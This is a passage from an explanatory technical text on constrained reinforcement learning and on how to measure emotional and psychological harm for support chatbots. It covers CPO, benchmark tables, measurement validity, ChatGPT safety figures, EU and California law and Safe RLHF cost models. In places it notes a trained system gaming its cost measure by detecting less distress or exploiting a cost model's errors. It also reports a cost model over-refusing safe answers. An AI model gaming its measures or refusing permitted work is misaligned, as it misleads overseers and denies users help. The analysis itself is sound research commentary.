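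The working algorithm also approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy, and uses these approximations to calculate a new multiplier for each update. It shortens the step if recorded data suggest that the new policy would exceed the limit. If no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, that update ignores reward and only reduces cost. Most of the experiments also added a safety margin to the cost, equal to a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

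In these experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a circle wider than the permitted area, or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, while a multiplier method with the same step control often went over or under the limit. A four-legged robot trained with the multiplier method seemed to stay within the limit until about round 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. On the same task, a fixed penalty with a weight of 1 led to very large costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

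### Benchmark results

CPO has done less well in later comparisons, starting with the one in Safety Gym. Belouadah and colleagues ran twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to that benchmark, again with a budget of 25. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets, for four of the methods on seven tasks. PPO-Lag is a standard multiplier method and CPPO-PID adds PID control.

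| Task | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Car, pressing buttons | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.7 (23.4) |
| Car, reaching goals | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.1 (24.0) |
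| Point, pressing buttons | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 7.0 (25.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Point, reaching goals | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CPO and CPPO-PID each ended over budget on four of the seven tasks and PPO-Lag on three, mostly by small margins. CSPO stayed within budget on all seven and had the highest reward among the compliant methods in the table on each. But on an eighth task, with a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID earned a reward of 2,798 within the budget and CSPO 2,008.

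A method's own inventors obtained these results with five random seeds, setting α to 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for the others. Some differences are small compared with the uncertainty. PID control was competitive when the cost came from speed, but it earned less than a third of PPO-Lag's reward when the robot had to find its way around hazards. Its constants may have suited one kind of task better than the other. The evidence supports adding some immediate response to the current excess over the limit, but it doesn't establish a ranking of methods that would carry over to an app.

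### What failure looks like in training curves

A developer who plots reward, cost and λ after every round can recognise several problems, including oscillation, which appears as waves in the cost followed by waves in λ. In the three-place example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also trained a version that took one gradient step per round. The multiplier for R₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. During the delay, both λ and the shortfall kept growing.

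Smoothing can hide oscillation completely. A four-round moving average of the invented app's cost is a flat line at 1.5 from round 7 onwards, although the cost in any single round is 0 or 6. If the company stopped training in a random round of the cycle and released that round's policy, it would have a one-in-four chance of releasing an app that prompts on every distressed day. The company needs to test the policy it intends to release, because the average cost over several rounds is not the cost of that policy.

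A multiplier that keeps climbing has two possible causes. The policy may be learning slowly, in which case the cost eventually falls, often too far, and the reward collapses with it. Or there may be no policy that can meet the budget. For example, the earlier cost of 1 per distressed day totals 6 under every policy, so a budget of 5 can't be met. With η = 0.1, λ then rises by 0.1 every round forever while the cost stays at 6. More training won't help, so the designer has to change the budget or redefine the cost.

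Developers can stop λ from climbing by capping it, and Belouadah and colleagues assume such a cap in their theory. But a multiplier that stays at its cap acts as a fixed penalty. If the app's cap were 1.4, λ would reach it in round 5 and stay there, and the app would keep prompting on every distressed day. The flat line for λ on the plot would look reassuring even though the cost remained at 6.

Rare harms cause a failure that is harder to see, because the update uses a measured cost that may miss them altogether, as in HC-RLHF's test. Suppose the budget allows 0.01 missed crises per month for a group of ten users and the policy's true rate is 0.02. A batch of 100 simulated months has a 13% chance of containing no missed crises. If it contains none, the multiplier falls even though the policy's true rate is twice the limit. Belouadah and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their method,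 whose slope estimates become noisy when costs are sparse.

Violations during learning may not appear in the reported results. The table above covers only the last 100 rounds of training. Belouadah and colleagues also measured how often each method went over budget and how quickly it recovered. This is more informative, but they counted violations only after the first 30% of training. With their own method, the four-legged robot took an average of 3.6 rounds to get back within budget where the cost responded weakly to the parameters, and 5.3 where it responded strongly. In the invented app, the entire lasting excess of 13.5 harmful prompts per user arises in the first three rounds, so a measure that began later would miss it.

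## Defining and measuring an emotional, psychological or ethical harm

Every training method described so far needs a number for the cost of each step. In a simulator, a program can compute it by checking for collisions. Keerthana and Gupta want the number to represent emotional and ethical violations in apps for people with depression, addiction or serious mental illness, and no program can check for those as directly.

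### A proposal that leaves the numbers open

The state in their proposal has three parts, s = [u, h, e]. The first holds slowly changing facts about the user, such as a diagnosis, and the second holds the user's history with the app. The third, e, is an estimate of the user's emotional state, which a separate model derives from the wording of messages, the tone of voice or the user's own reports. The expected discounted total of the cost, C(s, a), has to stay within a threshold d. The reward is a weighted sum:

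$$R = w_{\text{eng}}\,r_{\text{eng}} + w_{\text{emo}}\,r_{\text{emo}} - w_{\text{safety}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{safety violation}].$$

Here r_eng measures engagement, r_emo measures how well the action suits the user's emotional state, and the last term subtracts a fixed penalty for each safety violation.

Keerthana and Gupta describe a simulation that could test this design but report no results from it, although their conclusion mentions experiments. Their example has two user states (neutral and emotional) and two actions (engage and disengage). Engaging a neutral user earns a reward r₀ and engaging an emotional one incurs a cost c₁, but they give neither symbol a value, so nobody can calculate the best policy. The invented support app has much the same structure, and it gave an answer only because its numbers were made up.

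The proposal also includes no procedure for setting the threshold d or for choosing what it represents. In the proposal, d depends on the domain and can represent tolerance for inappropriate recommendations, for user distress or for clinically unsafe actions, which need very different limits. A d of 1.5 a month would be far too lax for clinically unsafe actions, while many people have more than 1.5 distressed days a month without any app.

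The design penalises safety violations in both the reward and the constraint. Suppose w_safety in the invented app is 1 for each prompt on a distressed day. Each such prompt then gains 0.5 instead of 1.5. Sending it still increases the reward, so the app uses its whole budget as before, and only the multiplier changes, from 1.5 to 0.5. If w_safety is 2, each prompt loses 0.5, so the app sends none. In this example, the extra penalty either leaves the policy unchanged or makes the budget irrelevant. It would make sense if the penalty and the cost covered different harms, but Keerthana and Gupta don't define either precisely enough to tell.

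The planned simulation assumes that a user's emotional state improves when the system engages sensitively and worsens when the system disengages or ignores them, so a policy trained there cannot learn that some distressed users want to be left in peace. The algorithm also allows the model that estimates emotions to keep learning alongside the policy. If that model's training rewards a lower measured cost, it can help to meet the budget by detecting less distress.

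### From a construct to a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends using their methods for computer systems. The unobservable thing, such as distress, is called a construct, and an observable quantity that stands in for it is called a proxy.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word such as "distress". The designers narrow this to an explicit definition, in which they must specify the observable signs that the construct causes or consists of, and how to combine them. They then build instruments, such as a questionnaire or annotation guidelines, which produce the measurements.

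Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept to a measurement instrument, which leaves annotators to rely on their own ideas of what the concept means. Keerthana and Gupta's formula uses emotional violation as a measurement, although their proposal leaves it as a background concept. Writing the definition down also lets people without technical training object to it, since users of a support app can dispute a sentence about what counts as pressure much more easily than a classifier's code.

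A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result while the construct stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the score was probably unreliable.

Validity means measuring the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical spending. Black patients had received less care than white patients with similar needs, so their spending was lower, and they made up only 18% of the patients the program selected. Even with perfectly accurate spending records, the program would have favoured the wrong people, because it used spending to measure need.

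They list seven kinds of evidence for validity. For a program that detects distress in messages, a designer could ask whether the messages it flags look distressed to a reader (face validity) and whether it covers all the forms that distress takes, including silence (content validity). Its ratings should agree with an established questionnaire (convergent validity) and shouldn't merely track swearing or bad news (discriminant validity). The ratings should also help predict who later seeks help (predictive validity) and fit what people already know, such as that distress is common after a bereavement (hypothesis validity). The designer also has to consider how using the program affects people (consequential validity), since users who know it reads their messages may stop writing honestly.

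An average budget tolerates unreliable measurements much better than invalid ones. If each user's distress rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 10,000 users is typically off by only 0.02 points. If users understate their distress by 1 point because they fear the consequences, the average is off by 1 point however many users there are. Averaging doesn't help individual users, because the app still acts on each person's own rating, including its error.

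*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that unreliable and invalid measures need different fixes. If a measure is unreliable, the theory behind it may still be sound, in which case only the instrument needs work. An invalid measure may still be useful for measuring something else.

### Distress, dependence, manipulation and dignity

Distress is the easiest of these four harms to define, because people usually know when they feel it. Testing whether a measure of it is reliable is harder. The test requires measuring the same thing twice, but distress can change within hours, so two different ratings may both be right. Asking again after five minutes avoids this problem, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it. An app that asks more often collects more data, but it also puts more of a burden on people who are already distressed.

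For dependence, even finding a proxy is difficult. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Most of that happens outside the chat, over weeks. An hour a night with a chatbot may replace an evening with friends, or it may be the only conversation a housebound person has all day. The usage logs are the same in both cases, so to distinguish them the designer would need to know what each person would have done without the chatbot.

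Manipulation cannot be measured reliably by the most obvious method, which is to ask people. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits describe manipulative techniques as ones that influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. The better such a technique works, the less likely its target is to report it.

Part of the Commission's test is whether people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A company could estimate this for a group by randomly giving some users a version without the suspect technique and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. But honest advice changes decisions too, so somebody would still have to judge whether the technique influenced people through their reasoning or bypassed it.

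People already disagree about how to define loss of dignity. Wallach and colleagues work through a related case, text that demeans social groups. They start from a definition that includes dehumanising or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. They translate it into linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease, and add up how often each pattern occurs.

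A colleague might notice that this list omits common slurs. People with disabilities might object that it leaves out being called "inspirational", which the speaker may well intend as a compliment. Adding up the counts also treats every pattern as equally bad. A system that suppresses such text may refuse to help members of these groups write about their own experiences.

Even a complete list of patterns would cover only what a system writes. Someone who accepts Nozick's side constraints may regard the invented app's prompts to distressed people as wrongs, even if no prompt contains an insult and the users never find out why they were prompted. A measure of hurt feelings would also miss these wrongs.

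### Discomfort that helps

Distress can also occur without harm. In exposure therapy, people with a phobia deliberately face what frightens them, and the fear is part of the treatment. If a chatbot's cost were the distress that a session causes, training would discourage it from offering this treatment or telling someone that their business plan has a serious flaw, and would encourage flattery.

One way to separate harm from useful discomfort is to look at what happens later. Suppose an exercise in the invented app raises a user's distress by 2 points on the day and lowers it by 0.5 points on each of the next ten days. The cost is 2 if measured only on the first day and −3 if measured over all eleven. The running total stays positive until it reaches zero on the fourth day after the exercise, so whether the exercise counts as a harm depends on how long distress is measured.

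Later improvement isn't enough to justify the discomfort, though. A harsh message that shames someone into working out may improve their mood within a month, but they may still object that they never agreed to it. A good therapist explains an uncomfortable exercise beforehand, gets the patient's agreement and stops when the patient asks. The app's state should therefore include what the user has agreed to, so that the same prompt can have a cost for one user and none for another. Agreement is imperfect evidence too, because a dependent or manipulated user may agree to almost anything.

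Keerthana and Gupta's measure of emotional alignment captures none of this. It is the share of steps at which the user's emotional state and the action have the same sign, positive or negative, but they don't explain how to assign a sign to an action. If the sign stands for tone, a gloomy reply to a gloomy user counts as aligned and an encouraging one does not.

### Instruments and their errors

People filling in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, report how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, compared the scores with interviews by mental health professionals. A score of 10 or more identified 88% of the people with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of those without it. If 10% of an app's users are depressed, then out of every 1,000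 users the questionnaire would flag 88 who are depressed and 108 who are not. Because it covers two weeks, it suits an occasional check but can't show whether a user is distressed today.

Loneliness lasts longer than a bad mood, so repeated measurements of it are easier to compare. Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, found a correlation of 0.73 between scores a year apart on a 20-question scale. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, and some is probably due to people becoming more or less lonely.

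Such scales vary in reliability. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) covers 889 datasets and finds that every family of constructs has a substantial share of measurements with a reliability below 0.80. Personality measurements had the highest median reliability under one method of estimation, but about one in eight still fell below 0.80. Under another method, personality ranked towards the bottom. A reliability of 0.80 means that about a fifth of the variance in scores is error. If a scale with that reliability has a standard deviation of 6 points, the typical error is 6 × √0.2, or about 2.7 points, so a change of 3 points in a single user could easily be noise.

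Questionnaires also rely on assumptions about how people express distress. Arthur Kleinman reported in 1982 that most of the neurasthenia patients he studied in Hunan met the criteria for major depression, although they complained mainly of headaches, poor sleep and other bodily symptoms. A questionnaire that screens for sadness could miss people like them.

Clinicians can ask follow-up questions, but they often disagree. Researchers usually correct their agreement for chance with a statistic called kappa,

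$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Regier and colleagues (2013) reported a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression.

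A program that recognises emotions can rate every message without bothering anyone, which is useful if the app needs a daily cost. For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky and colleagues had people label 58,000 Reddit comments as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. The classifier they trained on these labels had an average F1 score of 0.46. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Newer models may well do better, but they can't remove a limit in the labels, which record what readers thought the writers felt and were never checked with the writers.

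All the annotators were native English speakers from India, and they may have read sarcasm or understatement differently from readers in the writers' own countries. Programs that estimate emotion from the voice are often trained on the speech of actors, who tend to express emotions more clearly than most people do when they are upset. Keerthana and Gupta acknowledge that emotion estimates can encode cultural and linguistic biases, and they recommend monitoring, fairness audits and a way for people to override the system.

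Behavioural traces, such as session length and late-night use, have little recording error and are more accurate than people's own estimates of how much they use an app. Parry and colleagues (2021) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.38 between reported and logged use of digital media. But logs measure use, which can understate harm in people with less access, just as medical spending can understate their need for care. A teenager who shares a phone with siblings can't chat at three in the morning and so seems less dependent than one who has a phone to herself. A limit based on late-night use would protect the first teenager less, even if both were equally attached to the app.

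An app could combine these instruments by rating messages every day, giving a questionnaire to a sample of users each month and asking clinicians about doubtful cases. The questionnaires and clinicians' judgments would then give a rough estimate of the error in the daily ratings, at least for the users who answer.

### Sensitive conversations on ChatGPT

OpenAI has published estimates from ChatGPT, a product in use. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how ChatGPT should respond to them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses or rating actual ones. The table shows the company's figures from October 2025, just after it updated GPT-5.

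| Measurement | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Responses that followed the taxonomy in automated tests, before and after the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

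The improvement looks much larger in the automated tests than in the clinicians' ratings. For emotional reliance, the test results imply that undesired responses fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%, whereas the clinicians found a reduction of 42%. Part of the difference may arise because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. But the tests check whether responses follow OpenAI's taxonomy, which the company also used to teach the model, so a high score is weaker evidence that an independent clinician would approve.

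Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71–77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, and how much depends on the share of responses they considered undesirable, which OpenAI does not report. If they considered half undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

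Disagreement on this scale makes a tight budget hard to check. If every response has a right verdict, and each clinician misses it independently and equally often, 74% agreement means that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time. A clinician who reviewed 1,000 good responses would reject about 150, so one clinician's ratings could not confirm that fewer than 1% of responses were undesired. If the clinicians disagree because they hold different views of good care, there may be no right verdict.

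Rare harms are also harder to measure. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector of emotional reliance catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users. Among 100,000 users with a true rate of 0.15%, it would flag 135 of the 150 real cases and about 999 other people. If the company then halved the true rate, flags would fall by only 6%, from 1,134 to 1,067. A multiplier based on the raw count would barely change.

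The company can correct for false alarms with

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m - f}{s - f},$$

where m is the share of users flagged, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of real cases that the detector catches. But this requires a very accurate f. If the company believes that f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.26% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI itself warns that small differences in method can change such figures significantly.

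OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals with danger that becomes clear only over several messages or conversations. ChatGPT can now use short notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In simulated long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

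OpenAI does not report starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The update contains no new estimates of prevalence or clinician agreement, and it concerns acute danger, not emotional reliance. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. In CMDP terms, the notes become part of the state, so an error in one can affect later responses even when the current message is clear.

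### Disability weights as a common scale

A designer putting several psychological harms under one budget needs a common scale of severity. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how much health people lose to diseases and injuries worldwide, has one. Its disability weights run from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Multiplying a condition's weight by the number of people who have it gives the years lived with disability, so two people who spend a year in a state with a weight of 0.5 lose one healthy year between them.

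In 1996 the weights came from a panel of ten health experts who evaluated 483 health states. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, critics objected to relying on such a small group, and recent versions use the judgements of over 60,000 members of the public. Respondents read descriptions of two health states and choose the healthier one. A statistical model turns these choices into weights.

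Some countries have their own weights. *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach* uses Korean weights of 0.551 for mild, 0.756 for moderate and 0.838 for severe depression. The GBD weights that Salomon and colleagues published in 2015 are 0.145, 0.396 and 0.658.

The choice between these two sets can reverse a decision. One version of the invented app might leave two previously well users mildly depressed for 30 days, while another might leave three mildly depressed users severely depressed for 30 days. The cost is the number of healthy days lost.

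| Version of the invented app | Korean weights | GBD weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two users go from well to mild depression | 2 × 0.551 × 30 = 33.1 | 2 × 0.145 × 30 = 8.7 |
| Three users go from mild to severe depression | 3 × (0.838 − 0.551) × 30 = 25.8 | 3 × (0.658 − 0.145) × 30 = 46.2 |

With a budget of 30 healthy days, the Korean weights allow only the second version and the GBD weights allow only the first.

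Differences in method may explain part of this gap. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people in Japan that used methods comparable to the GBD's. Its weights correlated strongly with the GBD's, but for 55 of 226 health states (24.3%) the two differed by more than a factor of two. A company with users in many countries would have to decide whose weights to apply to which users.

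The weights also leave out most of the harms a support app might cause. *Depressive disorders in Brazil* explains that the GBD's definition of a major depressive episode requires at least five symptoms for at least two weeks, so an afternoon of distress doesn't qualify. Manipulation and loss of dignity are missing because respondents judge which person is healthier, and deceiving people does not necessarily make them less healthy.

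The weights that do exist involve a good deal of judgement. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* reports that experts wrote the short descriptions of depression for the 2010 study. Dysthymia, a milder and more persistent form, had no weight of its own and was given the one for mild depression. *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders* covers 204 countries and territories, but it relies on surveys from the United States and Australia to estimate how many cases of depression are mild, moderate or severe.

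Finally, using the weights means assuming that harms can be added together. At 0.145 each, seven people with mild depression for a year count for slightly more than one person losing a year of life. Anyone who agrees with Raz that some harms are incommensurable will reject that sum. Disability weights can't supply the app's daily cost, but they could still be useful in a trial of the app that diagnoses depression by interview, if the designer checks whether other weights would change the result.

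### Psychological harm in law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The prohibition applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) similarly prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

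The European Commission describes psychological harm as adverse effects on mental health and on psychological and emotional well-being. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The Commission notes that such harm can accumulate, may not be apparent at first and is harder to measure, so authorities have to assess each case. The Act does not define "significant" harm, but the Commission suggests considering the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, as well as the vulnerability of the people affected. Brief, reversible effects may count as less significant unless they are frequent.

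A designer could use these criteria as a checklist for a cost function, but the Commission doesn't give them numbers or weights. A low average cost wouldn't necessarily show compliance either, because significant harm to one person can be enough for the prohibition to apply if the other conditions hold. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they may consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to each person. The prohibition doesn't cover harm from outside causes that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as depression caused by events in someone's private life.

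The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which regulates companion chatbots, does not define psychological harm or dependence. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and they must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law doesn't specify.

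Neither quantity in the law works as a harm budget. The three-hour limit applies to the time between reminders, and a user can come to harm well before then. The number of referrals may rise because more users are in crisis or because the operator has become better at noticing them. A budget on referrals would reward an operator for missing people who need help.

Earlier versions of the bill included stricter provisions that the final law omits. The July 2025 version would have required operators to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). Another of the Legislature's analyses describes a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement, along with independent audits. These provisions would have restricted what a company may reward, whereas a CMDP can keep engagement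 as the reward and limit only the cost.

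## Learning the cost from human judgements

Questionnaires and statutes don't give a support app a cost for each message it sends. A designer who cannot specify that cost can instead ask people to judge examples and train a model to predict their judgements. Dai and colleagues did this for chatbots in Safe RLHF, and many later papers build on their method or dispute it.

### Two judgements of each answer

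Crowdworkers in Safe RLHF first labelled each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories: hate speech, discrimination, violence, property crime, privacy violations, drugs and weapons, non-violent wrongdoing such as cheating, sexual content, controversial topics, misinformation about ethics or safety, terrorism, self-harm, animal abuse and child abuse. The list does not include distress or dependence.

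The crowdworkers' separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If chance agreement was 50%, as for a random choice between two answers, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33. Separating the questions helped, but agreement on safety was still low.

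The cost model learned from crowdworkers whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with them, not from a random sample of the public. Of about 200 candidates, the 70 who stayed had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers also checked a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of those labels. This is hard to reconcile with the 66.53% agreement between crowdworkers, because two people who each match the researchers on 90% of answers must match each other on at least 80%. Perhaps the researchers approved any label they found defensible.

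### A zero point between safe and unsafe

Rankings alone cannot support a budget, because they only show which of two answers is worse. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the rankings intact but could put a harmless chatbot far over its limit. Safe RLHF uses the safety labels to fix the level. For each pair of answers to a prompt x, let y_w be the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one. Training adjusts the cost model C to minimise the average over all pairs of

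$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

Here, s is +1 for an answer with a harmful label and −1 for one with a safe label, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has a clearly higher cost. The other two terms are small when harmful answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs, which puts the boundary between harmful and safe at zero.

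Suppose the invented support app has two possible replies to a message, one labelled harmful and one safe. Costs of 2 and −1 give a loss of 0.49. Costs of 5 and 2 differ by the same amount, but the loss rises to 2.18 because the safe reply now has a positive cost.

A cost of this kind measures how likely raters are to object to an answer, not how much damage the answer does. Under the label terms, a cost of 2 means an 88% chance of a harmful label. A mild insult that every rater recognises can therefore get a higher cost than advice that would do lasting damage but seems dangerous to only some raters. A budget nevertheless adds these scores up as if they were amounts of harm.

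Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as C ≤ 0 for every answer the chatbot might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they instead limited the average cost to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. In each round, they collected new judgements, retrained both scoring models and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest version to find prompts that still drew harmful answers.

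The share of test answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds, a large improvement for a 2023 chatbot with 7 billion parameters. But many of the test prompts came from the same 14 categories or the same attacks, so the result is weak evidence about harms outside the list. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds predicted the correct safety label for only 85.83% of test answers and the correct harm ranking for only 70.44% of pairs.

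Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Training with weights of 0.5 or less neglected harmlessness, and training with weights of 5 or more neglected helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adaptive multiplier did.

Safe RLHF covered only single exchanges. Its cost model therefore could not distinguish the first reassuring reply in a conversation from the fiftieth, so it could not represent harm that builds up over the conversation. Dai and colleagues left longer conversations to future work.

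### Later methods that keep an average limit

HC-RLHF and RAD kept the learned cost and changed the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the cost model. They point out that five safe answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. They argue that the comparisons therefore outweigh the labels and push the cost of the least safe answer above zero.

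This argument holds only if training counts each label once, but the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes an answer's label in every pair that contains the answer. If all scores start at 0, each of that answer's four comparisons pushes its score up with a strength of ½, and a single label would push it down with a strength of only ½. In the published loss, the label also pushes four times, which cancels the comparisons. As the scores of the safer answers fall, the comparisons weaken and the answer's score ends up below zero.

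Their experiments are more convincing. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 of them safe. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rejected an answer that recommended calling a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues blame oversensitivity to keywords. But when the model did accept an answer, the experts agreed 91.5% of the time, about as often as when the replacement accepted one (90.8%). Much of the problem may therefore be that zero, the model's cutoff between safe and unsafe, is in the wrong place for unfamiliar prompts.

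The replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled answers, without rankings. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so harmless answers can no longer offset harmful ones with negative costs. An answer is labelled unsafe if any of its content could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. Dai and colleagues had tried a plain safety classifier and found it much less effective than their combined loss. The two papers used different data, which may explain their conflicting results.

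Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

This works well in the invented app. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, it penalises only harmful prompts beyond the budget of 1.5, so any λ above 1.5 makes prompting on one distressed day in four the best policy. The designer still has to choose a large enough λ without knowing this threshold. Their theorem guarantees that the policy exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For the app, with a maximum reward of 33 and an ε of 0.1, the guarantee requires a λ of at least 330, although any value above 1.5 would work.

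The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy. Despite the word "certifiable" in the title, the limit still applies only to the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Human judges compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts and preferred it in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with ties counted as half. On 120 prompts designed to trick the chatbot, the method produced 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF produced 22. But the cost model used to rate these answers was also used to train the chatbot, which can learn to exploit that model's errors.

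Another line of work tries to make training cheaper. Safe RLHF needs three trained models: one for reward, one for cost and the chatbot itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, need only two. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on rankings without a separate reward model. Their starting point is that training usually keeps the chatbot π close to an earlier version π_ref, with a strength β. For a given λ, the best chatbot then satisfies

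$$r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

The method first uses DPO to train a chatbot on the helpfulness rankings. Its probabilities reveal the difference in reward, Δr, between any two answers. The method then trains a second chatbot on the harm rankings, using the equation to express the difference in cost:

$$\Delta c=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\Delta r-\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

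Suppose one answer is more helpful by 1, the last term is 0.4 and λ is 2. Then Δc is 0.3, which predicts that raters will call this answer the more harmful one 57% of the time. If they do so more often, training makes the answer less probable. Rankings give only differences in cost, so deciding whether to raise or lower λ requires a separate estimate of the average cost. Du and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost. In their tests, the method outperformed SACPO, which also needs two models, and roughly matched its variant P-SACPO.

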